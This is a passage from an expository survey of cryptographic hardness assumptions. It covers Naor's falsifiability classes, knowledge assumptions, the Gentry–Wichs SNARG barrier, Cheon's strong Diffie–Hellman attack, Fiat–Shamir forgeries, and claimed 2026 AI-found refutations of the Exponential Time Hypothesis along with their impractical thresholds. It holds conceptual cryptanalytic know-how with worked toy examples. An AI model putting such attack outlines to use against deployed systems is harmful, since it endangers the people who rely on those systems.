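Zhou gives a separate derivation with a more concrete hard polynomial. It is defined on k points, where the edge between each pair has one of q labels. Each point has a variable for every combination of labels on its edges, so a labelling of all the edges determines one variable per point. The polynomial is the sum, over all labellings, of the product of these k variables. With three points, this is the trace of a product of three q × q matrices. The polynomial is in VNP because it is a sum over labellings and each labelling is easy to check.

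If a small circuit could compute this polynomial, the polynomial would be a sum of a few terms. For each term, the points could be split into two groups, each with at least roughly a third of the points, so that the term has low rank across the split. Zhou uses geometry to show that so few of these terms cannot add up to the polynomial. If each point has M variables, the circuit needs at least about M^(c√k) operations for some constant c and arbitrarily large M. Since k can be as large as we like, no fixed power of M is enough for every k.

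In 2017, Michael Forbes, Amir Shpilka and Ben Lee Volk, and independently Joshua Grochow and colleagues, proposed an algebraic version of the natural-proofs barrier. It replaces the truth table with a polynomial's list of coefficients, and the test for hardness is a small algebraic circuit. The barrier would hold if every such test wrongly classified some easy polynomials as hard. Nobody has derived this from a standard cryptographic assumption, because the usual pseudorandom functions are not low-degree polynomials with small algebraic circuits. Even an algebraically natural proof of VP ≠ VNP therefore would not have to break any cipher.

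Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thinks diagonalization should let the two companies' proofs evade the natural-proofs barrier. That may not be the whole explanation, since Zhou's lower bound for the labelled-edge polynomials seems to come directly from geometry and rank. The algebraic barrier may never have existed.

### Why this does not settle P versus NP

*A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) notes that if VP equalled VNP in a version without arbitrary constants, every problem in NP would have polynomial-size Boolean circuits. Proving that some NP problem needs larger circuits would therefore also prove that version of VP ≠ VNP, but VP ≠ VNP is not known to imply a lower bound for Boolean circuits.

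Algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones. They have to produce the correct polynomial for all values of the variables, while a Boolean circuit needs only the right answer on particular strings of bits and can manipulate those bits in any way. Fortnow gives an example of the difference. Deciding whether even a very simple Boolean circuit can ever output 1 is NP-complete, but deciding whether an algebraic circuit of the kind in VP computes a nonzero polynomial is easy, because a nonzero polynomial is rarely zero at a random point.

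Someone attacking a cipher also works with bits, so the new theorem does not rule out any attack on RSA or a lattice scheme. Even a similar lower bound for Boolean circuits would show only that the permanent is hard in the worst case. The permanent is at least as hard as any problem in NP, so factoring could still be easy even if the permanent is hard.

Researchers disagree about how close a proof of P ≠ NP is. Fortnow does not expect to see one in his lifetime, from a person or a machine. Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks it will need new mathematical methods (New Scientist, cited in 张 (2026), *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*). Aaronson had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. A day later, after OpenAI proved its lower bound for matrix multiplication, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT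 HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that a proof of P ≠ NP felt close for the first time. He also expects AI to find surprising new algorithms, some of which will break cryptosystems now in use.

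## Falsifiable, standard and non-standard assumptions

Nobody can prove a hardness assumption, so cryptographers need another way to choose among them. They call a few assumptions, such as the hardness of factoring, standard because many researchers have studied them and many schemes depend on them, though the term has no exact definition. A new assumption has no such record, so the first thing to look at is its form, especially how anyone would find out if it were false.

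Moni Naor's *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003) opens with a story in which Alice tells Bob that she has designed a signature scheme with very short signatures. When Bob asks what the scheme assumes, she answers that someone who has seen many signed messages can't sign a new one, which is hardly different from assuming that the scheme is secure. To avoid this circularity, Naor classified assumptions by how hard it would be to show that they are false.

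### Naor's challenges

In Naor's framework, an assumption states that no algorithm running in time t solves random instances of size n with probability greater than ε. A challenger publishes a random puzzle, and a "falsifier" tries to solve it. If the assumption is false, some falsifier must be able to solve nearly every such puzzle. Conversely, anyone who can solve the puzzles must be able to break the assumption. The classes differ in how much work the challenger has to do:

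- An assumption is efficiently falsifiable if generating a puzzle and checking a solution take time polynomial in n and log(1/ε).
- It is falsifiable if these steps may take time polynomial in 1/ε instead.
- It is somewhat falsifiable if checking may also take as long as the falsifier's own program, so that the challenger can run the program and see whether it succeeds.

The first two are far apart in practice. For ε = 2⁻⁴⁰, log₂(1/ε) is 40, while 1/ε is about a trillion.

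A factoring challenge needs some care because the assumption could be false even if only one product of two primes in a billion is easy to factor, and a single random challenge would almost certainly miss the easy cases. Naor's challenger therefore publishes a random hash function h, which maps long strings to shorter ones, and a value c, and asks for any two n-bit primes p and q with h(pq) = c. Enough products satisfy this equation that some of them should be easy to factor, and the falsifier can try them all. To check an answer, the challenger only has to multiply p and q, compute one hash and test two numbers for primality, so factoring is efficiently falsifiable.

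This trick doesn't seem to work for RSA, where the task is to find an e-th root modulo N. A falsifier could choose a prime N, which makes roots easy to find, and the cheating couldn't be detected from the root. The challenger therefore has to generate about 1/ε moduli and ask for a root modulo any one of them, so Naor classes RSA as falsifiable.

The decisional Diffie–Hellman problem (DDH) is to distinguish g^(ab) from a random element of the group, given g^a and g^b. As with the discrete logarithm problem, anyone can turn a given instance into a random one. To find the discrete logarithm x from g^x, for example, we can pick a random r, solve g^(x+r) instead, and subtract r. An algorithm that solves one random instance in a thousand will then solve any instance after about a thousand tries, each with a new r. Since easy instances therefore can't be rare, Naor puts both problems in the efficiently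 falsifiable class. For DDH, the challenger has to send many instances and keep the answers secret, because a guess is right half the time.

Learning with errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005, is the problem of solving random linear equations modulo q that contain small errors. Anyone can check a solution by substituting it into the equations and seeing whether the errors are small. A challenger can publish about 1/ε instances, so LWE is at least falsifiable.

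The security of AES, the standard secret-key cipher, is harder to test. An attacker may ask for encryptions of messages she chooses based on earlier answers, so a fixed puzzle can't represent the attack. The challenger can only run her program and answer its queries. This makes the security of AES, and of Alice's signatures, somewhat falsifiable. Naor's main open problem is to design a cipher as fast as AES whose security rests on an efficiently falsifiable assumption.

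### Knowledge assumptions

Some assumptions fall outside all three classes. Take the 11 powers of 2 modulo 23, and suppose we receive g = 2 and h = 13, where h = g^x for a secret x. The task is to output g^z and h^z for some z. We can pick z = 3, for example, and compute 2³ = 8 and 13³ mod 23 = 12. The knowledge-of-exponent assumption is, in essence, that every feasible method in a large group is equivalent to picking z and computing the two powers. More exactly, for every efficient program that outputs such pairs, there is an efficient companion program that outputs the same pairs together with z.

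To refute this, someone would have to present a program and prove that it has no companion. Running the program isn't enough, because a companion might exist that nobody has found. The refuter would have to prove that something is hard to compute, and cryptographers lack proofs of that kind. A fast algorithm for discrete logarithms would make the assumption true, since the companion could then compute z from g^z. Schemes that use the assumption would generally fail anyway, because they also need discrete logarithms to be hard.

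In 2004, Mihir Bellare and Adriana Palacio showed that a related assumption is false if discrete logarithms are hard. In this version the program also receives g^a, g^b and g^(ab), and has to output some C together with C^b. The assumption was that a companion program could write C as a power of either g or g^a. Bellare and Palacio picked random r and s and set C = g^r · (g^a)^s, for which C^b is easy to compute from the other inputs. A companion that wrote this C as a power of g or g^a would reveal a, which is the discrete logarithm of g^a.

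### Succinct proofs and the Gentry–Wichs theorem

Knowledge assumptions are common in work on succinct non-interactive arguments (SNARGs). A SNARG is a short message that convinces a verifier that an NP statement is true. The message might be only a thousand bits long when the solution to the NP problem is a million. Blockchains use SNARGs to check large batches of transactions with little computation. Many SNARGs require a common reference string, which a trusted party generates and publishes beforehand. A SNARG is sound if no efficient prover can get a false statement accepted.

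The soundness of a particular SNARG is hard to falsify. A forger could present a formula and an accepted proof that it has a solution, but the challenger would also have to confirm that the formula has no solution, which might take exponential time.

Designers would prefer to derive soundness from a simpler assumption. Gentry and Wichs (2010) showed in *Separating Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments From All Falsifiable Assumptions* that the usual kind of proof can't do this. They call an assumption falsifiable if it describes a game between an adversary and an efficient challenger that can decide whether the adversary won. Most later papers use this definition, which is broader than Naor's second class because the game can be interactive.

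| Assumption | Naor's class | Falsifiable for Gentry and Wichs |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring is hard | efficiently falsifiable | yes |
| DDH is hard | efficiently falsifiable | yes |
| RSA is hard to invert | falsifiable | yes |
| LWE is hard | at least falsifiable | yes |
| AES is secure | somewhat falsifiable | yes |
| Knowledge of exponent | none | no |
| A particular SNARG is sound | apparently none | apparently not |

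Their theorem covers black-box reductions, which use a forger only through its inputs and outputs. No such reduction can base the soundness of a SNARG for NP on a falsifiable assumption, unless the assumption is false anyway. The proof needs statements whose truth is very hard to determine, such as "this string is an output of the pseudorandom generator G". Its main steps are as follows:

1. Imagine a forger with unlimited computing power. She picks a random string, which is almost certainly not an output of G, and searches for a proof that the verifier accepts. Such proofs must exist for most false statements. Otherwise, trying all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ thousand-bit proofs would distinguish true statements from false ones, and we can choose a generator with a long enough seed to resist an attack of that length. A more careful version of this argument shows that she can make her proofs look like honest ones.
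2. Now imagine an efficient imitator, who picks a seed, computes G's output and proves the true statement honestly. No efficient program can tell the imitator from the forger.
3. Suppose that a reduction wins the assumption's game whenever it has access to a successful forger. It wins with the unlimited forger.
4. Replace the forger with the imitator. The reduction and the challenger are both efficient, so they can't detect the change, and the reduction still wins.
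5. The reduction and the imitator together are now an efficient program that wins the game without forging anything. The assumption was therefore false from the start.

The fourth step requires an efficient challenger, so the argument doesn't apply to knowledge assumptions. Campanelli, Ganesh and colleagues, in *Impossibilities in Succinct Arguments*, point out that the theorem has more exceptions than cryptographers usually assume. It covers only short reference strings and forgers who choose the statement after seeing the string. They extended it to systems that prepare a long string for each computation, at least for reductions that keep the security parameter fixed. Chen and Jin (2026), in *On the Impossibility of SNARGs with Short CRS*, proved a similar barrier for forgers who must choose the statement before seeing the string, but only for restricted kinds of reduction and under further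 assumptions.

Other designers have avoided the barrier by assuming that obfuscation withstands even subexponential-time attacks. In *SNARGs for NP from Unprovability of Mathematical Theorems*, Hsieh, Jain and colleagues rely on LWE and other more familiar assumptions, but also assume that a weak system of arithmetic can't prove certain theorems about lower bounds. A mathematician could presumably refute this last assumption by proving one of those theorems in that system.

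### Assumptions made to fit one scheme

Koblitz and Menezes (2010), in *The brave new world of bodacious assumptions in cryptography*, complained that newcomers to the field expect a few well-studied problems and instead find a "menagerie of ornate and bizarre mathematical problems". Goldwasser and Kalai (2015), in *Cryptographic Assumptions*, similarly complained that many new assumptions are hard to separate from the schemes that use them. Their main principle is that an assumption should be independent of the construction. Roughly, they want problems that one efficient program can generate and whose solutions another can check, without interaction with an attacker.

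This is stricter than Gentry and Wichs's definition of falsifiability. Alice's assumption is falsifiable by their definition, because a challenger can play the signature game with an attacker and see who wins, but Bob still learns nothing new from it.

But new functions sometimes need new assumptions. The Gentry–Wichs theorem implies that anyone who insisted on black-box proofs from falsifiable assumptions would have to do without most SNARGs. Public-key cryptography also began with a tailor-made assumption. Diffie and Hellman simply assumed that an eavesdropper couldn't find the key in their key exchange, and this became standard later, after other people had attacked it and built other schemes on it. The first obfuscation candidates, from 2013, relied on assumptions close to the constructions themselves, but the 2021 construction avoided such assumptions. A rule against tailor-made assumptions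 therefore seems more sensible for systems about to be deployed than for research.

### Assumptions that weaken with use

Some newer assumptions are families that depend on a number q. In the strong Diffie–Hellman problem, the attacker receives g, g^α, g^(α²), …, g^(α^q) and has to compute the next element, g^(α^(q+1)). In a typical scheme, q grows with the number of users or signatures. Each extra element might help the attacker, and *Security Analysis of the Strong Diffie-Hellman Problem* (Cheon, 2006) showed that some of them do.

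Suppose the group has prime order p. The best general method of finding α from g^α alone takes about √p steps. Cheon's attack also uses g^(α^d), where d divides p − 1. Modulo p, α^d has only (p − 1)/d possible values, and the attacker can find the right one in about √(p/d) steps. Only d numbers have that d-th power, so finding α among them takes about √d more steps.

The powers of 2 modulo 23 give a small example with p = 11 and d = 2. The attacker sees g = 2, g^α = 13 and g^(α²) = 9. The nonzero squares modulo 11 are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9. She tries these as exponents of 2 and finds that 2⁵ mod 23 = 9, so α² = 5. The square roots of 5 modulo 11 are 4 and 7, and 2⁷ mod 23 = 13, so α = 7. She has five candidates to search and then two, instead of ten. In a large group, she could also compare two lists to search each set in a number of steps roughly equal to the square root of its size.

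Cheon applied this attack to a broadcast encryption scheme on an elliptic curve with a 151-bit group order. The ordinary attack takes about 2⁷⁶ group operations. Cheon's takes about 2⁶⁷ with 2³² users and about 2⁵⁰ with 2⁶⁴ users. A thousand processors, each doing a million operations a second, could finish 2⁵⁰ operations in two weeks. The attack needs a suitable divisor d of p − 1, or of p + 1 for a slightly weaker version, and Cheon found that most of the standard curves had one. At best, when d is near √p, the attack halves the bits of security.

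Larger groups can compensate for the attack. For 80 bits of security with 2⁶⁴ users, Cheon recommended a prime of about 220 bits. The attack still takes exponential time, so it doesn't refute the strong Diffie–Hellman assumption in its asymptotic form.

The attack can also affect schemes whose assumptions don't mention a list of powers. In one blind-signature scheme, the signer raises numbers to her secret exponent x without knowing what she is signing. An attacker can submit a disguised g^x, recover g^(x²) from the reply, and repeat the process to get higher powers. Cheon stressed that the scheme's security proof was still correct, but that users had to work out how much security it guaranteed after many signatures.

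### Hash functions as random oracles

Designers adopted the strong Diffie–Hellman assumption partly to avoid another non-standard step, the random oracle heuristic. With this heuristic, a designer proves a scheme secure assuming everyone can query a random oracle, then replaces the oracle with a hash function such as SHA-256. The resulting schemes are fast, but no hash function is a random oracle, because a short public program computes all its outputs. The designer has to hope that no attacker can exploit the difference.

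In 1998 Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi constructed schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. In their signature scheme, the signer treats each message as a program, runs it on an input that depends on the message, and reveals the secret key if the output equals the hash of that input. An attacker has almost no chance of writing such a program for a random oracle, but can obtain the key with a real hash function by submitting the function's own code as the message.

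Nobody would deploy that scheme, and for many years the known failures were all similarly artificial. The heuristic's most important use today is the Fiat–Shamir transformation, which turns an interactive proof into a single message. Instead of receiving random challenges from the verifier, the prover computes each challenge by hashing the conversation so far.

In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov broke a more natural example, a system for proving that a program produced a stated output. The verifier checks an equation between polynomials at one point, which the hash function determines. A false equation fails at nearly every point, but the attacker can write a program that computes the hash to find the point in advance, then adjusts its output so that the false equation holds there. The cryptographer Matthew Green concludes in *How to prove false statements part 2*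 (2025) that ideal models can make people confident in completely insecure schemes.

*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extended the attack to variants of two other proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, in which a program generates the statement to prove. The proposed fix is to compute the first challenge from the generated statement instead of from the program, and Fenzi proved that this change blocks this attack. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Bruce Schneier did not expect the 2025 result to lead to practical attacks and called the vulnerable cases highly contrived. Fenzi describes the protocols as natural and deployed. Both descriptions seem fair, because the proof systems are ordinary but the attacker has to supply a very unusual program, which is a real concern for a service that accepts programs from strangers.

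Deployed proof systems have also failed without any assumption being false. OtterSec (2026) forged proofs in six of them by exploiting mistakes in how their code computed the Fiat–Shamir challenges. Separately, designers had estimated the security of such systems using unproven conjectures about error-correcting codes, and *Small-field hash-based SNARGs are less sound than conjectured* (Fenzi and Sanso, 2025) showed that the estimates were too high.

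### Form and truth

An assumption's form affects how easily people could learn that it is false, but that is separate from how likely it is to be false. The Merkle–Hellman knapsack was excellent for a public challenge, and Brickell collected the $1,000 that Merkle offered to anyone who broke the version with repeated multiplication. DDH is efficiently falsifiable, and it is false on elliptic curves with a pairing, an operation that lets anyone check whether c = ab. AES ranks below factoring on Naor's scale, yet a large quantum computer would break factoring and, as far as anyone knows, leave AES with long keys secure.

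Logical implication is a better guide to whether an assumption is true. Anyone who can compute discrete logarithms can solve the computational Diffie–Hellman problem, and anyone who can solve that can solve DDH. So in any given group, discrete logarithms are at least as likely to be hard as DDH. Naor's classes don't follow this order, since an efficiently falsifiable assumption can imply one that isn't efficiently falsifiable.

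Naor also acknowledged that the classification ignores how long people have tried to break an assumption. The classification does help build such a record, because a published challenge gives outsiders something definite to attack. An unsolved challenge is weaker evidence if the people able to solve it would rather keep their method secret. A ranking by form also can't capture all the effects of a public break. Wikström (2019) observes in *Anomalous Look at Provable Security* that a party that breaks one assumption can reduce trust in any other.

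## Asymptotic breaks and practical breaks

When people say an assumption has been "broken", they may mean any of several things. One is an asymptotic break, an algorithm that changes how the computation needed for an attack grows with key size. Such an algorithm can refute the assumption in the form theorists use and still need more computation than older attacks for every key in use.

A new attack can also remove bits of security at the sizes people use, and if it removes enough, the attack becomes practical to run. Both happened in July 2026 to HAWK, a signature scheme based on structured lattices. The Hacker News (2026) reported that an attack by Anthropic cut the work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸ for HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, and that Anthropic used it on two keys. For HAWK-512, the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still far more operations than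 anyone can perform. The attack takes exponential time, so it does not refute the assumption that no efficient algorithm breaks HAWK.

Finally, a scheme can fail even if its hardness assumption holds. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to break eight published constructions without solving any of the underlying problems. In one commitment scheme, the sender could open a commitment to any message. Programming errors can also make a scheme insecure without refuting its assumption, and Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview found such errors in several major cryptographic libraries.

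### How a polynomial attack can lose to an exponential one

Suppose the best known attack on a cipher with an n-bit key takes 2^(n/2) steps, and researchers then find new attacks. The table uses invented formulas and lists each attack's running time in bits, meaning the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps.

| Key length n | Old attack, 2^(n/2) | Polynomial, 2³⁰⁰ × n³ | Subexponential, 2^(4n/√log₂ n) | Improved polynomial, 2³⁰ × n³ |
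|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 64 | 321 | 194 | 51 |
| 256 | 128 | 324 | 362 | 54 |
| 512 | 256 | 327 | 683 | 57 |
| 1,024 | 512 | 330 | 1,295 | 60 |

The first polynomial attack is faster than the old exponential one only for keys longer than about 656 bits, so it is slower against users whose keys are 128 to 512 bits. But if someone later reduces the constant from 2³⁰⁰ to 2³⁰, a 512-bit key could be broken in 2⁵⁷ steps, which a large organisation could carry out. Switching to longer keys would hardly help, because the attack's running time grows only polynomially with key length.

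The subexponential attack is faster only when √log₂ n is greater than 8, which means keys of more than 2⁶⁴ bits. This threshold depends heavily on the constant in the attack's exponent. If the constant were 2 instead of 4, the threshold would fall to 65,536 bits.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, in which each condition is a clause such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) formulates ETH as the claim that, for some constant c > 0, no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(cn) steps, up to a factor polynomial in the length of the formula.

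Trying every setting of the n variables in a 3-SAT formula takes 2ⁿ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) mentions a 1985 algorithm by Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer that takes about 1.618ⁿ, and later researchers reduced the base to about 1.31. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) implies that the base cannot go below some constant greater than 1.

OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in late October 2026. According to Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI's paper is dated 17 October, and the company published it on 26 October with two other major results. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes these manuscripts as "raw research data", and the company asked outside experts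 to organise groups to make sense of them.

Both algorithms run in time 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)), or 2^(O(n/√log n)) if the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of n. They count the solutions rather than only deciding whether one exists, and *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) notes that they also work for clauses of any fixed length. Both companies published Lean proofs. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound, with (log log n)² in place of log log n, which is still enough to refute ETH.

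Simpler proofs soon followed. Cook describes one by Shiva Kintali that gives a separate algorithm with running time about 2^(εn) for each ε > 0. This also refutes ETH, because ETH requires a single constant c that holds for every algorithm. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites an elementary refutation that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted in November.

### How the algorithms work

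If a formula splits into two halves with no variables in common, we can count the solutions of each half and multiply. With 100 variables, this means trying 2 × 2⁵⁰ settings instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas don't split like this, so one of OpenAI's two methods gradually changes the formula until it splits.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) illustrates the method with two clauses, "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃". Five of the eight settings of the variables satisfy both. To count them with algebra, we give the clause "a or b" the score a + b − ab, which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. Then we multiply the two scores for each setting and add up the eight products.

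The clauses share x₂, so we replace x₂ in the second clause with (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃. The total becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 0 we have the original formula. At T = 1 the second clause is "x₃ or x₃", so the clauses no longer share a variable. The first clause has three solutions and the second has one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. Since the total is linear in T, we can use its value of 3 and slope of −2 at T = 1 to calculate that it is 3 + 2 = 5 at T = 0.

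For a larger formula, the total is a polynomial of higher degree. The algorithm evaluates this polynomial at several values of T that split the formula into groups of variables. It also uses slopes and higher derivatives to reduce the number of values it needs. Because the groups never separate completely, the algorithm must also try every combination of a few summaries, such as how many variables in a group are true.

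Each of the r groups has at most 2n/r variables, and the algorithm has to try every setting of a group's variables. Dias and Lima give r as roughly √log n/(log log n)². Ignoring constants, r doesn't reach 2 until n has about 25,000 digits. For smaller formulas, a single group can contain every variable.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains how Anthropic's algorithm takes a different approach. The algorithm converts the formula into K tables, where each pair of tables shares a string of bits. Exhaustive search would try every setting of the shared bits. The algorithm instead expresses the requirement that the tables agree as a sum of terms that are easier to compute, merges the tables into groups, and repeats the process on the groups.

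Each extra level of this process squares the number of tables the algorithm can handle and divides the exponent per shared bit by √2. For example, going from 16 tables to 2⁶⁴ takes four extra levels and cuts the exponent to a quarter. With K tables, the exponent falls as 1/√log₂ K, which is why √log n appears in the running time.

### The size at which they start to help

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large a formula must be before OpenAI's algorithms do anything other than exhaustive search. The algorithm with the better bound is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. For the algorithm with the variable T, the threshold is 2^(10^10) variables. Both thresholds far exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 2²⁶⁶.

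OpenAI's paper does not state the constant hidden in its bound. Dias and Lima calculated that if the constant were 2, the general bound would beat exhaustive search above about 10³² variables. This threshold rises to 10¹²⁶ if the constant is 3, and to 10³⁵¹⁷ if it is 10.

Such figures can fall quickly. Majdoddin, working with Claude, examined formulas with as many clauses as variables and found that Anthropic's original bound improves on the best known algorithms only above about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses. By 30 October, four days after the date on Anthropic's paper, Majdoddin had improved the algorithm, lowering this threshold to about 2⁴²⁰. For general 3-SAT, the estimated threshold fell from 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables to 2^(8.6 × 10⁹).

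### From formulas to ciphers

To invert a function this way, an attacker translates its circuit into a 3-SAT formula. A circuit with s gates needs about s variables, one for each gate's output. If z is the output of an AND gate with inputs x and y, the clauses "not z or x", "not z or y" and "z or not x or not y" force z to have the right value.

The new algorithms save at most a factor of about √log s in the exponent, where s is the number of gates in the circuit, so they beat trying every key only if s isn't much larger than the key length b. Circuits for AES have tens of thousands of gates. With 30,000 gates and a hidden constant of 1, the bound 2^(s/√ln s) gives about 2⁹³⁰⁰ steps, while trying every 128-bit key takes 2¹²⁸. The new method would be faster only if the circuit had about 300 gates or fewer.

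Longer keys help the attacker only if the circuit size stays almost proportional to the key length. Even s = b log b is too large, because b log b/√log b = b√log b, which exceeds b. The same obstacle arises outside cryptography. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of graph problems whose solutions must be connected. A natural encoding records a parent for each of the n vertices. Naming a parent takes about log n bits, so the formula has about n log n variables and the whole saving disappears.

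### Elliptic curves

The discrete logarithm problem on an elliptic curve is to find x from a point P and its multiple xP. For a b-bit curve, the best general attack takes about 2^(b/2) steps. The obvious translation into 3-SAT is hopeless because a circuit that computes xP has more than b² gates. It needs about b point doublings, each with several multiplications of b-bit numbers.

Akshima, Kiltz and colleagues at Bochum nevertheless found an algorithm with expected running time 2^(O(b/(log b)^(1/4))) for curves over prime fields, as kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, reports. The fourth root is what a combination of satisfiability with index calculus would give. Index calculus is an older approach to discrete logarithms that breaks the problem into many small relations. In this case it would work as follows:

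1. The attacker chooses a set of about 2^(b/m) points, for example those with small x-coordinates.
2. She takes a random combination of P and xP and searches for m points in the set that add up to it. Roughly one combination in m! has such a sum.
3. Each success gives a linear equation in the unknown logarithms. After about 2^(b/m) successes, she can solve for x.

Checking a sum of m points takes about m multiplications instead of b. If the attacker can encode this check with about mb variables, each search takes time about 2^(mb/√log b). A larger m makes the set of points smaller but each search slower. The two effects balance when b/m = mb/√log b, so m = (log b)^(1/4), which gives the Bochum bound for the total time.

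For a 256-bit curve, log₂ b is 8 and the formula gives m ≈ 1.7, so there is hardly anything to split. If the hidden constant is 1, the bound is lower than 2^(b/2) only for keys longer than 65,536 bits, and if it is 2, only for keys longer than 2²⁵⁶ bits. kjfriedo suggests that the work might explain the US National Security Agency's recent warning about an undisclosed elliptic-curve weakness, but nobody has shown that it makes a 256-bit curve any easier to break.

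A later paper by Shuchang Liu, Bingsheng Zhang and Kui Ren removes the randomness from the algorithm, assuming the construction in OpenAI's paper. 菅野, in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, worked through its procedure for P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve. One step, which tries all combinations, takes far more computation than the ordinary attack. 菅野 therefore sees no reason to change the 128-bit security estimate, though a faster way of doing the counting remains possible.

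Semaev (2015), in *New algorithm for the discrete logarithm problem on elliptic curves*, estimated that the problem could be solved in time about 2^(1.69√(n ln n)) for curves over fields of size 2ⁿ. This would beat the ordinary attack on several standard curves, but the estimate depends on an unproven assumption about systems of equations, and other researchers soon questioned that assumption.

### Structured lattices

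The equations in learning with errors (LWE) have the form b = a·s + e modulo q, where s is the secret and e is the error. With n unknowns and n equations, a direct circuit computes about n² products. With a structured lattice, these equations become a single multiplication of two polynomials with n coefficients, which takes much less computation to check.

The usual fast method of multiplying polynomials has about log n stages of n operations each, which would cancel the saving. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) avoids this by using a network of constraints with only two stages, so the network's size stays proportional to n. ChatGPT wrote the derivation with "a lot of prompting" from the cryptographer Nigel Smart.

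The attack also discards most of the bits in each number. Suppose q = 4096 and each error has four possible values. An equation that holds modulo 4096 also holds modulo 16, so the attacker can work with 4 bits per number instead of 12. If each entry of the secret is 0 or 1, there are 2ⁿ possible secrets. A wrong secret fits each of the n equations with probability about 4/16, so the expected number of wrong secrets that fit them all is about 2ⁿ × (1/4)ⁿ = 1/2ⁿ. The equations modulo 16 are therefore almost always enough to identify the secret.

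This attack is limited in generality as well as speed. It relies on OpenAI's theorem about contracting networks, and it is subexponential in n only if the number of bits in the error grows more slowly than √log n. The best-known theoretical guarantees for LWE require errors that grow at least as fast as √n, which takes about ½ log₂ n bits, so the attack is not subexponential for those instances. Smart does not give a size at which the attack would become advantageous, because the thresholds of the underlying algorithm are astronomically large.

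Lattice problems had subexponential algorithms before anyone refuted ETH. In *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (September 2026), Hu proved that certain versions of LWE without ring structure can be solved in time 2^(Θ(n/ln ln n)). The divisor ln ln n grows slowly, from about 1.9 at n = 1,000 to 3.0 at n = 10⁹. Hu adds that the analysis does not directly apply to ML-KEM, the main lattice-based standard for key exchange.

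### Which galactic algorithms became practical

Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan popularised the name "galactic algorithm" for a method that beats its rivals only on inputs too large to occur in practice. Naru News' *What is lattice-based cryptography?* reports that the cryptographers' group CIRG used the term for the quantum attack on module lattices that Anthropic released in November 2026.

Many such algorithms have never become useful. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven showed how to multiply n-bit integers in about n log n steps, but their argument applies only to numbers with at least 2^(1729¹²) bits. Programmers still use Strassen's 1969 method for some large matrix products, but not the asymptotically faster methods that came after it. The first deterministic polynomial-time test for prime numbers, from 2002, did not displace the older randomised tests. In all these cases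 the existing methods were good enough, so few people had a practical reason to make the new ones usable, but code-breakers have a much stronger reason to make a theoretical attack practical.

A theoretical advance can lead to practical algorithms within a few years. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best solution to a set of linear inequalities. In practice it was slower than the older simplex method, which takes exponential time in the worst case. Five years later Narendra Karmarkar found a different polynomial-time algorithm, and methods based on it are now standard tools. In cryptography, it was unclear whether the number field sieve would be practical for general numbers when it appeared around 1990, but by 1996 it had been used to factor a 130-digit RSA challenge number.

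The number field sieve had a much better growth rate than its rivals, so reducing its overhead was enough to make it practical. The ETH algorithms have a poor growth rate, which better engineering can't fix. According to Majdoddin, Anthropic's approach beats the best methods for general 3-SAT only if its exponent per shared bit falls to the order of 10⁻⁴. If the exponent were 1/√K, where K is the number of tables, reaching that level would take 100 million tables. If it were 1/log₂ K, it would take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

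Majdoddin proved that 1/log₂ K is the best possible for a class of algorithms that includes Anthropic's, and that no algorithm in that class can help with general 3-SAT on fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Dias and Lima found that the simplest form of OpenAI's method takes at least 2^(c√n) steps, for some constant c > 0, on random formulas with more than three clauses per variable. Neither limit applies to other kinds of algorithms, and Karmarkar's algorithm was a different kind from Khachiyan's.

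## Factoring and discrete logarithms in finite fields

A finite field is a finite set in which we can add, subtract, multiply and divide, such as the remainders modulo a prime. The best attacks on factoring and on discrete logarithms in finite fields both replace a single hard problem about a large number with many easy ones about smooth numbers, which have only small prime factors. For discrete logarithms, this approach is called the index calculus method.

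### Index calculus in small numbers

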